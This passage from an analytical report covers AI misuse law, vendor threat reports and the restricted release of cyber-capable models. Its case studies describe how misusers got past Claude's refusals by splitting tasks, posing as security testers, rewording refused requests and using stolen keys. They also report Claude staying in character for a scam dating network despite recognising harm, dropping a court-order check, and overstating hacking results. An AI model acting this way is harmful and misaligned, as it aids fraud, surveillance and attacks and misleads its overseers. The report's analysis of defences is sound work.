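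There is little public evidence of what happened to them afterwards. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its major cases, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrest or final judgment, though it records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases. Microsoft also claimed a "powerful deterrent impact", but its evidence is mainly the panic among the group's members, which does not show that other groups gave up similar schemes.

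Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) concludes that safeguards work only when technical and legal systems can enforce them. In this case, technical enforcement came first. Microsoft says the group would have kept using the stolen keys after September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. Microsoft did not sue until December.

OpenAI has since tightened its terms on resale. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists a new requirement that businesses get approval before giving others direct access to OpenAI's models. This will help OpenAI vet honest resellers, but people who steal access are unlikely to seek approval.

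### What the law expects a company to foresee

Microsoft was the plaintiff in that case and counted itself among the victims. People harmed through an AI system may instead sue its developer. Their claims will often depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company in the developer's position would have expected it. A developer can therefore be liable even if it never considered the danger.

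In the United States and Britain, the usual claim for carelessness is negligence. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury. How much care is reasonable depends partly on how likely the harm was. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

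$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose an extra safeguard would cost a developer $1 million a year and remove a one-in-100 yearly chance of a disaster costing $500 million. The expected yearly loss is $5 million, so by Hand's formula the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the developer can reasonably do without it. Judges rarely have figures like these, and the probability of harm is especially hard to estimate for AI misuse.

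Foreseeability also matters when a criminal, rather than the company, directly harms the victim. Courts often find that someone else's deliberate crime relieves the defendant of responsibility, but not if the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant should have been careful. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an American appeals court held a landlord responsible for an assault on a tenant in the hallway of an apartment building, because crime in the building had been rising while the landlord let its security decline. A developer that has seen people repeatedly use its system for the same crime is in a somewhat similar position. But the court relied on the landlord's relationship with the tenant, and a developer usually has no relationship with a stranger whom one of its users attacks.

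Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen or how bad it would be. This test is easier to meet than predicting the method and scale of the harm as well, which a developer would like to do. Scale still matters indirectly, because it affects how much a company should spend on prevention.

Product liability depends more on defects in the product than on the company's conduct. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. A chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs, even if it warns them not to. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, says that a warning is no substitute for a safer design when one is reasonably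 available. Terms that forbid misuse are therefore weak protection for a developer that could have blocked it at little cost.

Developers can argue that the maker of a kitchen knife foresees stabbings and is not liable for them. But a hosted chatbot can refuse some requests and answer others, while a knife can't be made to cut food but not people. The comparison fits better for dual-use requests, which a chatbot cannot refuse without also refusing many legitimate ones.

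Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot counts as a product in this sense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to proceed over alleged defects in its app. The decision did not establish that the app was defective.

American companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The protection may not apply to chatbots, because they write their own answers. TNW (2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the newsletter theinnovationattorney, treats the question as open. Treating it as open is safer, because rulings in individual cases do not bind courts across the country.

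### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This includes both careless use and deliberate abuse. The intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions and advertising. A provider therefore cannot ignore a risk just because it told users not to do something, since it has to consider foreseeable use against its instructions.

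However, the Act uses this phrase in its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must assess and reduce the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and tell customers about any that remain. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because somebody could ask it to help plan an attack.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it, including by red-teaming, and must assess and reduce that risk. The definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety and society, so these developers also have to anticipate misuse.

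The rules apply from different dates, some of which the EU changed in 2026:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| The European Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems, for the uses the Act lists | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
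| The same duty for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The duty that most directly mentions foreseeable misuse is not yet in force. The United States has no equivalent federal duty, and its government's guidance on misuse risk is voluntary.

Victims in Europe will also be able to use a new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not let companies exclude their liability by contract. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Planning a murder with a chatbot would be hard to fit into that description, so the directive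 may help victims of accidents more than victims of crime.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June. That same month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was jointly investigating OpenAI, and OpenAI said it was cooperating.

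Much of the litigation concerns self-harm, delusions and bad medical advice. The allegation closest to misuse is that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

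The suits mix two kinds of accusation. One is that OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped misuse, such as a person who already wants to attack a school asking ChatGPT for help with the plan. The other is that ChatGPT encouraged violence in someone who did not intend any, in which case the fault lies mainly with the system. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "encouraging people to hurt others", which sounds more like the second. OpenAI could answer the first by saying that the user broke its rules, but that would help little against the second. Designing ChatGPT to be agreeable could contribute to both kinds of harm.

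The states also make claims and requests that are not about misuse. Their complaints about OpenAI's own systems appear in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), and some of the suits ask for limits on AI that improves itself.

The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, as Virginia and Oregon do in their suits over Grok. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the chatbot. This approach has already won $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) adds that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement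 over children's safety.

To show that OpenAI hid a known risk, the states will want evidence of what its staff actually knew, such as test results, complaints and records of banned accounts. To show negligence, they could instead prove what a reasonable company would have expected, but they would also have to connect OpenAI's carelessness to particular injuries. The consumer claim may avoid much of the difficulty of proving that connection, because it is about what OpenAI told the public.

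OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. These include parental controls, reminders to take a break and, since August, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It said no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The reply addresses the allegations about children more directly than the one about violent attacks, because adults can also plan attacks.

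No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT helped anyone commit violence, whether OpenAI knew of the danger, or whether it misled the public. These are allegations in lawsuits brought by eight attorneys general.

### Whether a ban in the terms shows foresight

OpenAI's policies forbid using its services for "terrorism or violence". If a user plans a shooting with ChatGPT, the victims' lawyers can argue that OpenAI must have foreseen such use because it banned it. This argument is reasonable as far as the kind of misuse goes, since a company cannot forbid something that has never occurred to it. A specific ban is better evidence than a general one. For example, Anthropic's rule against creating networks of fake websites to influence AI systems' answers suggests that somebody had thought about that scheme. Because companies date their revisions, their terms can also show roughly when they became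 aware of a danger.

The argument that a ban proves foresight is weaker for broad clauses. Anthropic and Google both forbid users to break any applicable law. If that proved foresight, the two companies would have foreseen every crime committed with their systems, including new kinds of crime. Lawyers write such clauses to leave no gaps, and often draw on other companies' terms. OpenAI's ban on gambling does not show that the company expected gambling on any particular scale.

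Banning a use in the terms also does little to establish what the developer should have done to prevent it. Many foreseeable harms are too rare, or too expensive to prevent, for the law to require a precaution, and a developer can argue that its terms were one sensible measure among several. The terms do warn some users and state the company's intentions. But the warning goes to the person who may commit the crime, while the victim may never have used the system or agreed to its terms. The terms support a developer's claim that it took care if it also had good classifiers and active monitoring, but if it did little else, they are closer to an admission that it knew of the problem.

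If courts treated every ban as an admission that the developer foresaw the misuse, companies would have a reason to write vaguer terms, and users would know less about what was forbidden. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. It generally prevents plaintiffs from using safety measures that a company took after an injury to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A court might apply the same rule to a ban that a developer added after somebody misused its system. The rule would not protect the developer if the same misuse happened again, because the ban would predate the new injury and could help show what the company knew.

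## How Claude was misused, as recorded in Anthropic's reports of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published reports since March 2025 on accounts it closed for breaking its terms. The most detailed, from 10 September 2026, covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic sorts them into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (copying a model without permission by training another model on its answers). Anthropic had foreseen most of these kinds of misuse, since its policy already banned them. The cases are more informative about how people got Claude to help and how much they did with it.

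### How Anthropic measures uplift

Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, its scale (how many targets it can handle) and its depth. Anthropic does not define depth, but seems to mean how far people can get into a victim's systems, or into a subject they would otherwise need an expert for.

An espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state illustrates all three. The operators had AI agents test their malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, so this saved the operators time. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They also stole the software for a drone's vision system and worked out its design within days.

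Nobody ran these operations without Claude for comparison, so Anthropic's investigators have to judge what the operators could have done alone. This is easiest when a person plainly lacked a skill. One operator, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, knew no Arabic but used Claude for several days to try to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. Claude's contribution is harder to judge when the user is already an expert. Anthropic estimated that a virologist planning experiments on bird flu got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

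### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Several suspected affiliates used Claude. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for login details that their developers had left inside.

Once inside a company's systems, the affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data. Claude then explored the systems, wrote and ran programs, and summarised the results. According to Anthropic, the affiliates often did not themselves understand the systems. One affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud services in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, with AI agents doing nearly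 all the work.

Like Storm-2139, the affiliates used other customers' keys. They stole the keys to some victims' paid Claude accounts and used one of them to run further attacks for about three weeks. This also disguised the attackers, since their requests seemed to come from a legitimate business.

Anthropic banned the accounts, added measures to detect the same users, and contacted the authorities and victims. It does not explain how it first noticed these users. Before the bans, they had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, so the bans could only prevent further harm.

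### A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help run a local radio station's output. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists.

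Claude also did office work for the operator. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

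All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic, which then removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently missed the user, who made propaganda every day, perhaps because much of it resembled ordinary newsroom work.

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories describe how widely material spreads. The radio operation reached Category Four because it had a working station and local news outlets carried its stories. A French advertising agency's operation reached only Category Two. The agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. The amount of text a model produces is therefore a poor measure of the harm an influence operation does.

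### A surveillance system in Mali

One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but Claude left the check for a court order out of the dossier component at the subscriber's request.

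Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. In a similar case in Iran, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. The safeguards seem to have worked better against requests to spy on someone than against requests to write a program that does so. Anthropic's policy forbids both, so the company had foreseen the use of Claude for surveillance better than the way users would go about it.

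The ban stopped the consultant from getting more help with the design, but it did not affect the finished system, which runs on computers in Mali with a different AI model. Anthropic cannot take back software that Claude has helped to write, just as a developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights.

### A network of dating apps

A studio in China made more than 20 fake dating apps, mainly for users in the United States, and advertised the people on them as real. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personas on the apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to handle as many.

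The studio hired about one real person for every three AI personas to make video calls and convince users that the app was genuine. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages.

Claude almost never refused to play its role. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and a single conversation did not reveal that the user had paid to meet a human. Claude's failure is harder to excuse in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, where it stayed in character even though its reasoning had identified the harm. In some of these, users had mentioned serious illness or distress.

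Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other tasks. The studio had used resellers to get access and switch between accounts. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such networks, but does not say whether they caught this one.

### From advice to agents

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic had described a simpler romance scam, in which a Telegram bot wrote messages for scammers to send. The dating studio instead had Claude hold the conversations itself. Hacking changed in a similar way, though some of that change was visible in 2025.

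The August report also described a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it worked for a security company and was testing a client's defences, and it split the attack into small tasks. Claude performed up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the training company AI CERTs, which also notes that there was little independent evidence for such claims. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

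By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the use of AI agents to run operations had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the hacking operations it described, Claude carried out or coordinated the attack. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen keys, got into the internal systems of at least 14 political and related organisations. Free software now provides much of what an attacker needs to coordinate several agents. The most advanced groups were already running operations with agents in 2025, so the main change since then was that many more kinds of people could do so.

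People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Giving the AI more autonomy makes an operation cheaper and faster, but does not by itself make it more damaging.

A separate Anthropic study is a better guide to ordinary misuse, because it covers all 832 accounts in a dataset of bans for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of those users had AI make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A person can do that without letting an agent run the attack, so the published case studies may make full automation look more common than it is. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well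 they coordinate AI agents, and no longer for their technical skill.

The cases in the September report only partly support CyberScoop's reading that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Two members of a Chinese espionage group were undergraduates, for example, but they were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The groups that used Claude for weapons software already had expertise and hardware. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, more cautiously describes the attacks as cheaper rather than new, which fits the evidence better because the hackers relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and outdated software.

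### Refusals that gave way

In several cases Claude refused some requests, or filters blocked them, but the users still got much of what they wanted.

| Operation | What the safeguards stopped | What the users obtained anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police surveillance | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | After another attempt, guidance on controlling ten named citizens |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including one involving a defamatory dossier | Milder wording that let them keep building the same system |
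| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Recruitment messages and live translation of the replies |
| Malicious software for use in Iran | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the software, requested as harmless-looking tasks |
| Missile development in Yemen | Many requests | Guidance software, built over many separate sessions |

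The Iranian case is the clearest test in the report of decomposition attacks, in which a user divides the work into small pieces. The safeguards stopped nearly all the direct requests but were less reliable against this method. Researchers already knew about the method, so Anthropic could foresee its use. Preventing it is difficult because ordinary programmers also divide their work.

The users in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Before Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation software that works without Claude. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

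### Finding misusers and keeping them out

Investigators link separate requests to one misuser by looking for accounts that share payment details, internet connections or unusual instructions. They then try to identify the organisation behind the accounts. In the French advertising agency's case, the fake news sites used the same hosting, which let Anthropic trace them all to one Claude account.

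Anthropic can sometimes see an influence operation while people are still planning it, before any posts reach a social network. Once the material leaves Claude, though, Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies to follow it. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found two through tips: the one in the Central African Republic and one in Kenya. The tip about the Kenyan operation came from OpenAI, which had noticed a group returning to its own platform after a ban.

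Banning an account does little to stop someone determined to misuse Claude if they can easily get another. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to make fake political news. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now asks some suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. It also tries to recognise a group's habits so that it can find the same people under other names.

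The people behind the chikungunya grant application were harder to remove. They had used Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve, through a platform for life scientists. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

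Many of the platform's users also continued to use Claude through partner services that keep no records. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing monitoring for customers of this kind, which addresses part of that gap.

### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes an influence operation that spread further than any in Anthropic's report. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted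 so far.

The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to make some fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published was the local staff's own research. An operation can therefore spread widely with little help from AI, and a company that lists it as AI misuse may overstate how much the model contributed to the harm.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that misusers mostly added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones. This is less dramatic than Anthropic's account of hacking in 2026. The reports may differ because agents improved in the meantime, or because the two companies attract different users and choose different cases to report. OpenAI added in February 2026 that misusers seldom keep to one platform, and sometimes use several AI models for different stages of an operation. The dating studio did the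 same. A company that examines only its own model's part may underestimate the operation.

Google has a wider view of hacking because it draws on both what people ask its Gemini models and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that helps companies after a break-in. It can therefore study attacks from the victim's side, even when the attackers used someone else's model. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In May 2026 Google reported the first one that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks discovering it early may have prevented this.

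The latest report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google agrees with Anthropic that attackers are giving agents more of the work. Google has its own sources, so its agreement is useful evidence, although its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses the same findings to promote a security product.

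### How much outsiders can check

After the September report, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is partly justified, because only Anthropic has the conversations, and it withheld the names and countries of the biology laboratories.

Other investigators have confirmed parts of several cases. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the Russian spies' techniques, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. All Eyes on Wagner identified the people behind the radio operation. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories had described a commercial surveillance product that closely matched what one banned user was building with Claude. These accounts make it unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misunderstood the operations, but they do not show how much Claude contributed, which one would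 need to know to measure uplift.

Anthropic's admissions of failure are more believable because they are embarrassing. But it has an interest in other claims in the report, where it accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models and argues for giving only vetted users access to advanced biology, a policy it already favours. Because the cases are selected, readers also cannot tell from them what share of all misuse Anthropic catches.

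### Why the strongest models hardly appear

The misuse in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which was distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, including outside the cases it reported.

Anthropic points to the safeguards on these models, and the distillation campaign by the Chinese company Zhipu supports this. Zhipu, which is probably the exception, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Fable's filters interfered. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The filters protected Fable but moved the misuse to other models. Similarly, filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the bird flu research to two of its weakest.

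People also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Some investigations of Fable users may not have been finished by September.

Many misusers may not have needed a stronger model, since Opus and weaker Claude models were good enough to hold conversations on a dating app, write surveillance software and break into companies. This cannot be true of everyone, because one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

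People may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing. Someone skilled enough to disguise a request from Fable's filters might also know how to avoid the investigators. Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by publishing how many attempts per user its filters blocked on Fable and on Opus. Many blocked attempts on Fable would suggest that the filters were preventing misuse, while very few would suggest that people had rarely tried to misuse it or that the filters had failed to recognise their attempts.

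## Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon: release to vetted users first

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Mythos Preview partly because it had chosen who could use the model. On 7 April 2026 it announced that more than 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain widely used software, would get access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts first, on 30 September, but opened it to the public 13 days later. Both companies wanted to let defenders use the models before hackers could.

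### What Anthropic found before release

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an intruder could use, and an exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. Anthropic spent several weeks looking for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

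Some of the flaws were very old. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had for 27 years contained a flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Automated tests had run one faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The software's developers had repaired all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

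Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor on CyberGym, a test in which a model is given a description of a known vulnerability and must write code that crashes the program. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. DataNorth adds that Mythos Preview turned 72.4% of identified vulnerabilities into working exploits, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. That rate depends heavily on the target. In another test, the model worked backwards from recent security fixes and built 8 exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and 8 from 21 Windows fixes.

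Anthropic had no record of anyone misusing Mythos Preview, so it inferred the danger from these results. Many flaws go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find and exploit them. A model that supplies the skill cheaply could make attacks more frequent and more destructive, though Anthropic did not estimate how many more there would be. It also expected similar abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had no plans in April to sell the model to the general public, but it published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks.

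The step from test targets to real ones is the least certain part of this inference. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. But AISI's simulated networks have no staff or software defending them, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. As Quinn points out, AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

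### A jump in exploiting flaws, less clearly in finding them

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reached one conclusion about the model's ability to exploit flaws and another about its ability to find them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes part of this disagreement to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also too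 easy to show a difference between the best models.

For finding flaws, the evidence is more ambiguous. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The number was 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and an older model with that budget might also have found a great many. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it.)

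The evidence that casts the most doubt on Mythos Preview's capabilities comes from curl, a program for transferring data whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. Curl is only one program and was unusually well checked, so the result is weak evidence about neglected software.

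The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for the decision to restrict access, because an attacker has to do both, while a defender mainly has to find flaws and fix them. Exploits do help defenders, since a working one proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview helped defenders most in this way. Still, restricting the model kept attackers from using it to write exploits, the skill in which it had improved most clearly. The money may have contributed as much to the repairs as the model did.

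Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, nobody knows how much misuse an open release would have caused. GPT-5.5 is the nearest comparison, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's reasons for restricting Argon were similar. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep the model from hackers and to gather feedback from testers before a wider release. It also voluntarily gave the American government early access. Google described Argon as a leading model for finding and fixing critical software flaws. Early testers had used it to find a flaw that other advanced models had missed. The flaw was in software used by hospitals around the world and exposed sensitive personal information.

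The hospital flaw shows why a company might hesitate, since someone who wanted to steal medical records could have used the same discovery. But it is one example, Google chose it, and it concerns finding flaws, the ability that is hardest to measure.

The vetted experts got Argon through a programme called Fairwind. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google removed the model's guardrails for them. Argon is otherwise designed to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This explains how Google could open the model to the public so soon, on 13 October. Defenders kept an advantage after that date, provided the refusals held, because the public got a model designed to refuse to help with attacks.

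Thirteen days is enough time for experts to look for gaps in the safeguards, but far too little for the world's software developers to find and fix the flaws in their software. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, a much less dangerous model. Google relied more on the model refusing harmful requests and less on delaying its release.

### Who gets in, and what they can do there

Anthropic chose its first partners itself, beginning with 11: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. The more than 40 other organisations build or maintain critical software. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply separately. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own systems and to carry out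 penetration tests (attacks that a system's owner has authorised).

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 widely but limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to organisations that register. In June it made that version more permissive and more capable, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the updated version beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to its best models.

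| Developer | What vetted users got | What everyone else got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview | Nothing at first; from June, a model of the same class with safeguards |
| OpenAI, by June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses less | GPT-5.5 |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3 in controlled environments | The weights, after a two-week delay |
| Google, September | Argon without guardrails | Nothing for 13 days, then Argon with guardrails |

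OpenAI's arrangement lets ordinary users have a strong model for other work, but only safeguards keep the public from using some of its hacking ability, so a good jailbreak could unlock it. Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Those who qualify face fewer of the classifiers that block risky requests. Members of Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access.

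These programmes are a practical answer to the dual-use problem, because penetration testers can show who employs them. Stolen access is a known weakness of vetting. Storm-2139 used the keys of legitimate Microsoft customers, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did the same with Claude. A thief who got into a Fairwind account would have a model without guardrails. Anthropic's controls seem to have held for the first five months, though its investigators could have missed a careful intruder.

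### What defenders repaired

The best evidence of repairs comes from Mozilla. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the gains partly to better models and partly to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out useless results. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks when Anthropic worked with Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, which is nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

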